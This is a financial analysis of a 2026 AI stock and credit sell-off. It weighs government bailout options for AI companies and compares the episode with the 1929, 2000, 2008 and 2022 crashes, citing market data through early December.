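*AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026) uses "bailout" to describe the government's part in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November. President Trump said he had "convinced them", and Nvidia's shares rose 31% in a day. The episode shows that the White House was willing to intervene at the most important AI company after its shares fell. But persuading a board costs taxpayers nothing and is a much smaller intervention than guaranteeing tens of billions of dollars of debt.

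### What could Washington do?

The Federal Reserve can lend in an emergency, but since 2010 the law has barred it from designing a program to save a single failing company. A program must be open to a broad group, exclude insolvent borrowers and have the Treasury secretary's approval. The Fed used this power in 2020, when it offered to buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt. It bought only about $14 billion of bonds, because the offer itself did much to reassure other buyers.

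A similar program would mostly help companies such as Amazon and Oracle. The 2020 version was mainly for companies that had been investment grade just before the crisis, so CoreWeave wouldn't have qualified. Because CoreWeave rents out computers, it would go through ordinary bankruptcy rather than the government's special procedure for winding up a failing financial company.

Congress could fund a rescue, as it did for banks in 2008 and airlines in 2020. A president can take some steps with less help from Congress, as in August 2025, when the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, largely by converting grants into shares. Federal agencies could also rent unused computing power for defense or research. Paying $5 billion a year for idle data centers would protect their lenders much as a loan guarantee would, but officials could call it a purchase. This kind of help seems more likely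 than an open bailout, at least for companies that do military or intelligence work.

The best-known public exchange about guarantees took place in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips, then said she had used the wrong word. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI and that other companies would replace any lab that failed. Such promises are easy to make during a boom, and they don't bind a later government or the same one in a crisis.

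Governments may also have less money to offer. Vamvakidis and Wu say that high public debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave much less room to support the economy than in earlier crises. The Fed's rate, at 3.75–4%, can be cut further than it could in early 2020, but with prices rising 3.7% a year, large cuts would risk more inflation.

### The case against a rescue

Bank bailouts protect deposits and payments, which the rest of the economy needs every day. A neocloud's bankruptcy would threaten neither. Its chips would still work, and a court could let the company keep running them while lenders negotiated or a stronger company bought them. Shareholders and unsecured bondholders might lose nearly everything while customers noticed little. The harm would be greater if several companies failed at once and nobody had the money to buy their equipment.

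The four largest spenders are unlikely to need rescuing because their older businesses are profitable. Their size is as much a reason against a bailout as for one, since they could buy the useful parts of weaker companies.

Regulators can also reduce the need for a rescue by acting before a crisis. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that banks hold extra capital against loans to AI companies, private credit and similar borrowers, and that regulators limit how much a bank can lend to any one of these sectors. If a bank had to fund 20% of such a loan with its shareholders' money instead of 10%, it could absorb twice the loss before its own lenders were at risk. It would probably also charge more for the loan, which would slow risky building. Some of the lending might move to funds outside the rules, which is why the IMF wants limits on those funds' borrowing too.

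A promise of rescue would encourage lenders to take more risk, because somebody else would cover their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. If a company has a 10% chance of defaulting each year and lenders would lose half their money, they need about 5 percentage points of extra interest to break even. If they think the government would repay them in four out of five defaults, they need only 1 point. On $10 billion of debt, the company saves $400 million a year, and taxpayers take on an expected loss of the same amount without being paid for it. The company can then afford to borrow more.

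CoreWeave's bond prices suggest that lenders were not confident of a government rescue. Its unsecured bonds still yielded around 15% in November, after months of public talk about bailouts. If lenders had been confident, they would have bought the bonds until the yield was much lower. Amazon's low yields don't show whether lenders expect a rescue, because Amazon can repay its debt without one.

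## Do the crashes of 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022 fit?

People who argued about an AI bailout mostly had 2008 in mind. Others compared the sell-off with 1929 or, most often, with the dot-com crash of 2000. The telecom side of the 2000 crash fits best, because telecom companies also borrowed heavily to build infrastructure ahead of demand. But fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, and most of it lay unused when the crash came. Both differences from the AI build-out matter a great deal to lenders.

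### 1929: shares bought on credit

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What Can the Last Great Crash Say About the Next One?* asks whether investors are making the same mistake 97 years after the Black Tuesday crash of 1929. On October 3, Duprey (2026) warned in *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?* that margin debt had reached a level seen before some of the worst market collapses.

In the 1920s a buyer could often put down $10–25 for $100 of shares and borrow the rest. With $10 down, a 10% fall wiped out the buyer's money, and the broker sold the shares to recover the loan. By autumn 1929 many brokers had become more careful, but their loans still came to about $8.5 billion, which was 8% of US output and roughly a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The Dow fell 23% over October 28 and 29. By July 1932 it was 89% below its peak, which it did not regain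 until November 1954.

The 1929 crash itself caused few bank failures, because the New York Fed supplied cash and the city's banks took over loans that other lenders were calling in. The worst damage came later, when about 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933 and surviving banks cut lending. Most depositors had no insurance, and output fell by more than a quarter. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed for letting the money supply shrink by a third.

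US margin debt was about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2025, or 4% of output and less than 2% of the value of US shares. Investors who borrow to buy shares must normally put down at least half the price. Margin debt tends to set records when share prices do, so a record alone is weak evidence of danger. But the figure excludes much of what hedge funds borrow, and Korea's forced sales and leveraged funds showed that borrowing can still speed up a fall.

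The 2026 sell-off least resembles the 1929 crash in banking, where the 1929 crash did the most harm. Deposit insurance removes much of the reason for ordinary savers to run on a bank, and officials judged in 2026 that most banks could cope with AI losses. Kotlikoff (2026) warned in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that the S&P 500 might not recover in his readers' lifetimes. A 25-year wait like the one after 1929 is possible, but a banking collapse and a depression caused that one.

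### 2000: high prices and empty fiber

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) compared 2026 with 2000. He found that just before the October fall, the total value of US shares relative to the country's output was well above its dot-com peak. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. He doubted that they would keep the profits from AI, since cheap Chinese models were competing with theirs. He wrote that investors had valued the hyperscalers as future Microsofts, but that these companies might turn out to be "future WorldComs". He said he was less confident than when he called the housing bubble 20 years earlier.

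The match looks even closer for individual shares. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares the falls of seven technology companies that survived the dot-com crash, from their highs to the end of 2000, with their falls in 2026 up to November 22. Intel lost 60% in 2000 and 64% in 2026, while Nvidia lost 62% and 48%. The average loss for the seven was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. But the comparison leaves out companies that went bankrupt, and the worst of the dot-com crash came after 2000.

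*Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000"* (Lange, 2026) reports that Cramer, a television stock-market commentator, rejected the comparison with 2000 but saw a real threat in the debt. *Billionaire CEO* (Tiarsmith, 2026) quotes an unnamed chief executive who preferred a comparison with 1997 and told investors to keep buying what he called the biggest bubble of his lifetime. The Nasdaq Composite more than tripled between the end of 1997 and March 2000, but by October 2002 it was 29% below its end-1997 level, so the same advice in 1997 would have worked only for people who sold in time.

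The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% from peak to low, more than the 70% Krugman gives, and did not close above its March 2000 record until April 2015. Even a sound business could be a bad investment at March 2000 prices. Cisco, which made networking equipment, stayed profitable in most years and roughly tripled its revenue, but its shares took 25 years to regain their peak.

#### The telecom companies and their lenders

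Telecom companies laid fiber because they expected internet traffic to grow very fast. A popular claim in the late 1990s was that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one strand, so existing cables could carry far more traffic than their builders had planned. Less than 5% of US long-distance fiber capacity was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002.

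*The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) describes Global Crossing, a company founded in 1997 whose network reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded". It filed for bankruptcy 221 days later. Shareholders got nothing, but the founder had already sold $700 million of stock.

Lenders did badly too. The Economist estimated in 2002 that telecom companies owed around $1 trillion worldwide. WorldCom's main bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares, and many defaulted telecom bonds traded at around 20 cents. Equipment makers had also lent to their customers. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such loans, and when a customer failed, Lucent lost both the loan and future sales. Nvidia's and Broadcom's support for AI companies carries a similar risk.

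Krugman's comparison with WorldCom suits the neoclouds better than the hyperscalers. WorldCom hid billions of dollars of ordinary running costs by recording them as capital spending, and it had no other business to fall back on, as the hyperscalers do with search and online retail. CoreWeave publishes its losses, but it depends on new lending, as the telecom builders did. AI companies' access to that lending had already tightened before October. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) shows global AI debt issuance falling about 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, a drop that is hard to dismiss even though a few huge deals can distort monthly totals.

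Parekh also puts AI investment at 3.6% of US output, compared with peaks of 2.2% for railroads and 1.1% for internet and telecom. If AI customers spend less than expected, there is more investment to write off, relative to output, than in those earlier booms.

#### Why chips make worse leftovers than fiber

Much of Global Crossing's network is still in use. Buyers picked up failed companies' cables cheaply, and falling prices helped later internet businesses grow. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that if AI crashes, utilities and infrastructure funds will similarly buy assets at a discount while the original investors take huge losses.

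That works for only part of a data center. If a $100 billion fiber network lasts 25 years and nobody uses it for the first five, it still has four-fifths of its life left, worth $80 billion with straight-line depreciation. In the $100 billion AI project described earlier, the $60 billion of chips would have reached the end of their life after the same five years. The $40 billion of buildings would have three-quarters of their life left, worth $30 billion. The next owner would get less than a third of the original value, before any discount for a forced sale.

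Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, makes the same distinction. He expects lenders to recover most of their money from sites with a working power connection and to treat the chips much like unsold stock. He cites a 57% fall in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If resale values had fallen as much, a neocloud that bought $1 billion of chips with an $800 million five-year loan would still have owed $525 million after two years, against chips worth $430 million.

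Rents for old chips then rose in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Feeley's argument or with the view that AI was already where telecom was in 2001. Telecom builders in 2001 had cable that almost nobody was using, but in October 2026 customers were competing for chips, and Oracle's were in use nearly 98% of the time. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 12-fold in a year. This scarcity makes an immediate repeat of the fiber glut unlikely. A glut in 2028 is harder to rule out, because builders ordered so much more capacity for the following years and because telecom companies also saw a shortage of bandwidth before they overbuilt.

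Interest rates are a weaker part of the comparison. Mark (2026) points out in *The Fed's rate hikes helped trigger the dot-com crash* that the Fed raised rates from 4.75% to 6.5% around the 2000 peak. But the Nasdaq Composite rose 88% between the end of June 1999 and March 2000, while the Fed was raising rates. Higher rates probably helped end the boom but were a poor guide to when it would end.

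### 2008: did lenders know what they owned?

In August 2026, Michael Burry compared the AI boom with the 2008 crisis. *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008* (Moadel, 2026) reports that he pointed to circular financing, borrowing through off-balance-sheet companies, and captive insurers, which take on risk for the group that owns them. He thought these made it harder for outsiders to see how much the industry had borrowed. In July, *AI boom's hidden $500B debt* (Udinmwen, 2026) had reported fears of a "subprime data center crisis".

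Subprime mortgages went to people with poor credit. What turned their defaults into a world crisis was the way banks repackaged the loans. A simplified example shows how. A bank pools $100 million of mortgages and sells claims on the payments in three slices:

| Slice | Size | If the pool loses 10% | If the pool loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, paid first | $80m | No loss | No loss |
| Middle | $15m | Loses a third | Loses everything |
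| Bottom, paid last | $5m | Loses everything | Loses everything |

Few investors wanted the middle slices, so banks bought them from many pools, combined them and cut the result into slices again. Ratings agencies gave most of this new security the top grade, AAA, because they assumed the pools would not all go bad together. The pools did go bad together when house prices fell across the country. If every pool loses 20%, every middle slice is worthless, and so is the AAA security made from them. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

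Many holders had also borrowed heavily for short periods. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own money and nearly $384 billion of liabilities, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent. It borrowed up to $70 billion in overnight loans, which lenders could refuse to renew the next morning.

#### Is neocloud debt subprime?

The subprime label is fair in one sense, because most neoclouds borrow at junk ratings. But buyers of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds could see the junk rating and the yield of more than 9%, and the price fell within days when investors became nervous. Subprime securities kept their AAA ratings for months or years after the mortgages behind them had started to go bad.

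CoreWeave's contract-backed loans are a harder case. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) says that 96% of the company's debt carries a rate of 7%, thanks to customers with top credit ratings. That share can't be right for all of its debt, because about 9% of the total is convertible notes sold in the third quarter alone, which don't depend on any customer's rating. The reasoning is sound for a loan that Meta's payments cover, as long as CoreWeave keeps the data center running.

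The mistake of 2008 most worth worrying about is the assumption that loans would go bad separately, since so many data-center loans depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. Lenders can at least check for this shared dependence by reading the leases, while an investor in repackaged mortgages would have had to study thousands of borrowers.

Many off-balance-sheet companies in the 2008 crisis had financed long-term mortgages with loans of a few weeks or months. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, Citigroup had to take $49 billion of assets back onto its books in December 2007. Meta's Louisiana venture sold long-term bonds, so its lenders can't demand their money back in a panic. Private credit funds also borrow far less than Bear Stearns did. The fund in the earlier example would have to lose 60% of its loans before its banks lost anything.

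Burry's point about insurers is the most troubling because outsiders can see so little. AIG, an American insurer, nearly collapsed in 2008 after promising to cover losses on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money. Life insurers' customers usually pay a penalty to withdraw early, which makes a sudden run less likely, but a captive insurer could still hold too little capital against data-center loans. Private loans rarely trade, so the first visible signal was the fall in CoreWeave's public bonds. *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), a Reuters story reposted on Slashdot, called that fall one of private credit's clearest market tests in AI.

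The circular financing Burry alleges is more like Lucent's financing than like mortgage lending. He wrote that a growing share of Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement". That may be true of some AI labs' orders, but the hyperscalers still paid for most of their 2026 purchases with cash from advertising, shopping, software and cloud customers.

### 2022: a repricing that most companies survived

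Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, saw the fall in share prices as investors' judgment of how companies had financed AI, and thought the technology could do well even if many of its backers did not. He asked what AI was worth once borrowing was no longer so cheap, a question investors had last faced about technology companies in 2022.

At the start of 2022, the Fed's rate was close to zero. By December it was 4.25–4.5%, and the ten-year Treasury yield had risen from about 1.5% to 3.9%. An investor whose required return rose from 6% to 8.4% a year would pay 20% less for a profit due in ten years. The Nasdaq Composite lost 33% that year, Amazon about half its value and Meta 64%. Most of the businesses kept operating, and the index set a new record in February 2024.

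Meta's recovery is encouraging for the hyperscalers. In November 2022, with shareholders angry about its heavy spending on virtual reality, Meta laid off 11,000 people and trimmed its investment plans. Its shares nearly tripled in 2023. Amazon or Alphabet could try similar cuts to their AI spending, but CoreWeave couldn't.

The cause of the 2022 crash fits less well. Long-term yields rose by more than two percentage points that year, but by less than a tenth of a point at the worst moment of the October 2026 sell-off, and they then fell while chip stocks kept dropping. Large technology companies also depended much less on borrowed money in 2022 than in 2026.

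Most companies survived the 2022 crash, but it still helped bring down a lender. Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology startups, had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, and it failed.

### The four crashes and 2026 side by side

The valuation row shows share prices in the S&P 500, or its predecessors, divided by average yearly profits over the previous ten years, after inflation. The 2026 value is a rough estimate based on a ratio of about 40 a year earlier. Both prices and profits had risen since then. Debt is the borrowing most closely tied to each boom, as a share of US output. The telecom figure includes foreign companies. The 2026 figure covers only new debt issued by October, so the true total was higher.

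| | 1929 | 2000 | 2008 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to ten-year profits, at the peak | 33 | 44 | 27 | 38 | about 40 |
| Debt | Brokers' loans, 8% | Telecom debt, about 10% | Subprime mortgages, 9% | | New AI debt, 2% |
| Who held it | Banks, companies, wealthy individuals | Bondholders, banks, equipment makers | Banks, insurers, investment funds | | Bond funds, insurers, private credit funds, banks |
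| Idle capacity | | Over 95% of long-distance fiber | 2.9% of owner homes empty and for sale | | About 2% of Oracle's AI chips |
| Lifetime of the asset | | 25 years or more | 50 years or more | | Chips 3–6 years, buildings 20 or more |
| Fed policy rate at the peak | 6% | 5.75% | 4.75% | 0–0.25% | 3.75–4% |
| Fed policy rate a year later | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.25–4.5% | |

On this measure, shares were cheapest in 2007, before the crash that did the most economic harm since the 1930s. Investors can use high valuations to judge how far prices could fall, but who borrowed and who lent matters more for everyone else. AI-era shares were slightly cheaper than shares in 2000 on the same measure, although Krugman's ratio put them well above that peak. Both measures can be right because company profits are a larger share of output than they were in 2000.

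Rents for AI capacity could drop even if the idle share stayed well below the 95% seen in fiber. The share of owner homes standing empty and for sale rose from about 1.7% in the early 2000s to 2.9% in 2008, which was only about a million extra homes. But lenders were pulling back at the same time, and prices fell by more than a quarter.

### What can a past crash predict?

On October 6, the day the S&P 500 set its record, Burry posted that the stock market was in denial and that "Per 2000 and 2008, this stage lasts 6-9 months." *Michael Burry Predicts Investors Have Less Than 270 Days To Prepare* (Tiarsmith, 2026) points out that he didn't say when the stage had begun, what would follow or how far prices would fall. He was right about the direction, at least at first, but nobody can check the forecast without a starting date, and a similar warning in May preceded a 5% rise.

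Two episodes are also very few to base a timetable on, and people choose them because they ended badly. After the Dow lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987, it regained its old peak in less than two years, and no recession followed. The KOSPI fell by more than the median that Lee reported for past Korean crises.

The path of prices is also a poor guide. Krugman notes that the dot-com crash came in stages, with an early fall followed by a calmer period. The Nasdaq Composite fell 37% between March and May 2000, rose 35% by mid-July, and then fell 74%. In July, investors had no way to tell the rebound from a real recovery.

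Past crashes are more useful for working out who would lose money if AI revenue disappointed. After the 2000 crash, telecom shareholders lost nearly everything, unsecured lenders recovered perhaps a fifth to a third of their money, and customers got cheap bandwidth. Neocloud investors could take losses in a similar order, but they would probably recover less because chips lose value faster than fiber. Elon Musk predicted in a post quoted by Feeley that the more than 200 neoclouds would go through "guppy-level death and consolidation". His company SpaceX also borrows to buy chips.

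A glut of chips would probably end much sooner than the glut of fiber did. Suppose the industry has 50% more capacity than customers want, demand stays flat and everyone stops building. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth of the original capacity wears out each year and the surplus is gone in 20 months. The same surplus of fiber would take more than eight years to disappear if fiber lasts 25 years. Owners who could keep paying their lenders for those 20 months might then raise prices, but a neocloud with large repayments due in the first year might not last that long.

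## Did the October fall become a lasting decline?

The decline lasted for AI shares. By December 4 the Nasdaq Composite was 7.5% below its close on October 16, and chip stocks had fallen about twice as far. The wider US market had lost less, and shares in small companies had gained. Most of the S&P 500's later losses came in seven trading days in mid-November, when investors had new worries, including a leadership crisis at Nvidia.

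| | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | SOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 7,820 | about 27,600 | 13,218 |
| October 16 | 7,659 | 26,140 | 11,137 |
| November 25 | 7,183 | 23,586 | |
| December 2 | 7,401 | 24,689 | about 9,630 |
| December 4 | 7,297 | 24,187 | |
| Latest figure against October 16 | −4.7% | −7.5% | −14% |
| Latest figure against October 6 | −6.7% | −12.4% | −27% |

The December 4 closes come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The October 6 records for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite are estimates based on how far below them Sterling put each index on October 16. The SOX level for December 2 is calculated from the 35.9% gain for the year that EconoTimes reported. Big chip stocks fell hard two days later, so the SOX had probably fallen further by December 4. The narrower Nasdaq 100 recovered about 6%, from a close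 near 25,280 on November 20 to one near 26,890 on December 4.

### Late October

The S&P 500 changed little over the rest of October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) puts the index's November loss at about 2.6%, which implies it ended October near 7,540, 1.5% below its October 16 close. The largest technology companies reported results in those two weeks and mostly kept or raised their spending plans. Investors in the broader market seem to have taken this news calmly, but owners of chip stocks did not, and the SOX lost 6.7% on October 22.

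Stocks fell sharply again on Friday, October 30, and the losses grew during the day, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Move Sharply Lower As AI Concerns Resurface* (2026). The new bad news for investors was a poor forecast from Intel and a damaging New York Times story, published the day before, about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Intel's forecast probably mattered more, because AMD and Dell fell much further than Nvidia before the market opened.

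### What happened at Nvidia

The Times reported that Huang had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who worked for an Nvidia customer in Singapore, according to the summary in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (Steele, 2026). US intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*, and President Trump said the FBI was investigating her ties to Huang. Huang admitted being unfaithful to his wife. Nvidia's board refers to him as the reported target of a foreign intelligence effort.

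On November 12 NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would run the company temporarily. Eleven days later it announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The directors said they were satisfied with his candor and that, after hearing from senior US officials, they were confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

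While Huang was away, The Wall Street Journal also reported, on November 17, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was investigating Nvidia (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). Three days later, Reuters reported that SEC staff were examining possible accounting issues, but could not establish what they were. It noted that many such inquiries end without any action.

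#### Results that looked better than they were

On November 17, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, up 103% from a year earlier. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

That forecast implies growth of 12%, but the next quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after quarterly revenue had grown 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72%, so gross profit per week would stay at about $6.6 billion. Nvidia has usually beaten its own forecasts, so the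 real slowdown may be smaller. Still, shareholders who had paid for rapid growth had a reason to sell that had nothing to do with Huang.

The filing also shows how much Nvidia depends on customers other than hyperscalers. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion of its data-center products, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for more than half of the growth in data-center revenue. Not all of them borrow to buy chips, but the group includes the companies that lenders had become most nervous about.

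Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, three times the revenue it expects next quarter. If customers couldn't finance their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for much of what it had promised to buy.

#### How the shares moved

Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20 to $125.53. *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026) puts the loss for the week at 23%. Ma reports that the company had lost about $2.7 trillion, nearly half its market value, since its October peak. By then Trump was publicly calling for Huang to apologize and return, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026).

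The 31% jump on the day of Huang's reinstatement lifted the shares to about $164, almost exactly their November 13 close. This reversed one week of losses but not the earlier ones. The SEC inquiry was still open, so investors had apparently been more afraid of losing Huang, or the government's goodwill, than of the inquiry. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, gives one possible reason for fearing Huang's loss, quoting Elon Musk, who wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals rested on a handshake with Huang instead of a written contract.

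### The seven days that did most of the damage

On the morning of November 12, the October fall still looked like a brief setback for investors who held the whole US market. Nvidia's shares had dropped 12–14% at the open on the news of Huang's resignation, but by midday they were down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The price ticker on Financial News' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim chief executive as Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) showed the S&P 500 near 7,645, which was almost the same as its October 16 level.

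The index ended that day lower and fell on each of the next six trading days. On November 20 it closed near 6,960, down 9% from that morning and 11% from its record. Its gain for the year had shrunk from about 12% in mid-October to less than 2%.

This selling was broader than October's. On November 20 the Russell 2000 index of small companies lost 2.2% and the Dow 1.4%. Nvidia made up perhaps 6% of the S&P 500, so its 14% fall accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the index's 2.95% loss that day. Bitcoin fell from about $71,800 to $62,000 between November 12 and 20, and gold, which often rises when investors are frightened, lost 8%. Some investors may have sold whatever they could to raise cash, though gold also tends to fall when people expect higher interest rates. Britain's FTSE 100, which has few technology companies, lost 4.6%, about half as much as the S&P 500.

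Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributes November's losses to fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections and to expectations that interest rates would stay high. The fear of regulation was new, and neither cause depends on CoreWeave's debts. October's doubts therefore do not explain all of November's fall.

Reuters also reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. That ranking makes the month sound worse than it was, because a 2.6% loss in the S&P 500 was enough to produce it. The index had not lost even 1% in any November from 2009 to 2025.

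### A rebound and another fall

The week to November 27 was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026), and the S&P 500 gained nearly 5%. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters that a bounce had been "inevitable" after so much selling. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management thought the rebound could last because fast-moving investors who had cut their technology holdings would have to buy them back.

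AI shares kept rising into December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Luke Lango, who argued that sellers were losing their ability to push prices down because bad headlines no longer produced new lows.

More bad news came on December 4. OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below plan, and Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, and Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes that Wall Street lost its gain for the week. Lango was right about the indexes, which stayed above their November lows, but Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years.

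Interest rates and oil don't explain these later losses well. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.02% on December 4, slightly lower than on October 16. Brent crude had dropped from about $110 a barrel to under $92. Traders did put the chance of a Fed rate rise the following week at about 95%, and the two-year yield had risen from 4.72% to 4.8%, but those changes are much too small to have caused another 14% fall in chip stocks.

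### Could AI companies still raise money?

Anthropic's share sale was the largest test. In mid-October, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that existing and prospective investors were considering a lower valuation for the company. The sale went ahead on November 19. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and the shares ended their first day 17% higher, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, a November Associated Press report.

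This is more impressive because it happened in the middle of the S&P 500's seven-day slide. The index lost 2% that same day, according to the ticker on *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Investors had other good reasons to wait. If Anthropic keeps all the money, it will have enough to cover about nine months of its computing commitments at their average pace through 2030. Anthropic never has to repay that money, so the lenders behind its data centers are safer than before the sale.

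The share price is weaker evidence than the amount raised. The shares fell below $83 within a week, rose 15.9% on November 30 alone and stood about 45% above the offer price by December 4, according to Forlini. Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, had sold only about 5% of its shares. When so few shares trade, a modest number of buyers or sellers can move the price a long way. Early investors and employees usually have to wait some months before they can sell, and the price will be harder to sustain once they can.

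In December, OpenAI was still struggling to complete a funding round only a quarter the size of Anthropic's sale. Its revenue had stalled, and its operating losses were far larger than Anthropic's. Investors were still willing to put money into AI, but they had become choosier about which companies they backed.

Lenders were also selective, and CoreWeave had switched from unsecured bonds to loans backed by customer contracts. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record high on November 25, when the S&P 500 had already recovered 3% from its low. That price is better evidence of lenders' mood than the 2026 totals for AI debt, which can't show whether lending slowed after mid-October because they include the rest of the year.

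### Scare, repricing or longer fall?

The main evidence that the October fall was a brief scare comes from shares outside AI. On December 4 the Russell 2000 was near 2,772, almost 2% above its October 16 close, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). The Dow was only 2.4% below its own October 16 close. Investors who owned few technology shares had recovered most or all of their losses.

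In the debt market, the October fall looks lasting for the weakest borrowers. CoreWeave's credit did not recover when the stock market did, and the company changed how it raised money. Anthropic's sale doesn't contradict this, because its buyers were shareholders in a fast-growing company with more cash than it immediately needed.

AI shares were in a longer fall, so neither description fits them. The SOX had lost 27% from its peak, and traders commonly call a 20% drop a bear market. Chip stocks fell earlier than the broader market, with nearly 60% of their early-December loss having occurred by October 16, compared with about 30% for the S&P 500. South Korea's KOSPI fell much further than the Nasdaq Composite in November, but on December 4 both were 7.5% below their October 16 closes.

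The losses on December 4 suggest that investors still had the doubts that set off October's sell-off, as they again sold companies that depend on AI revenue and bought others. Only Nvidia faced questions about a late filing, yet AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Both companies have large agreements to supply OpenAI with chips. A weak jobs report that morning probably doesn't explain the losses, because the Russell 2000 lost only 0.3% and health care companies gained 1.6%.
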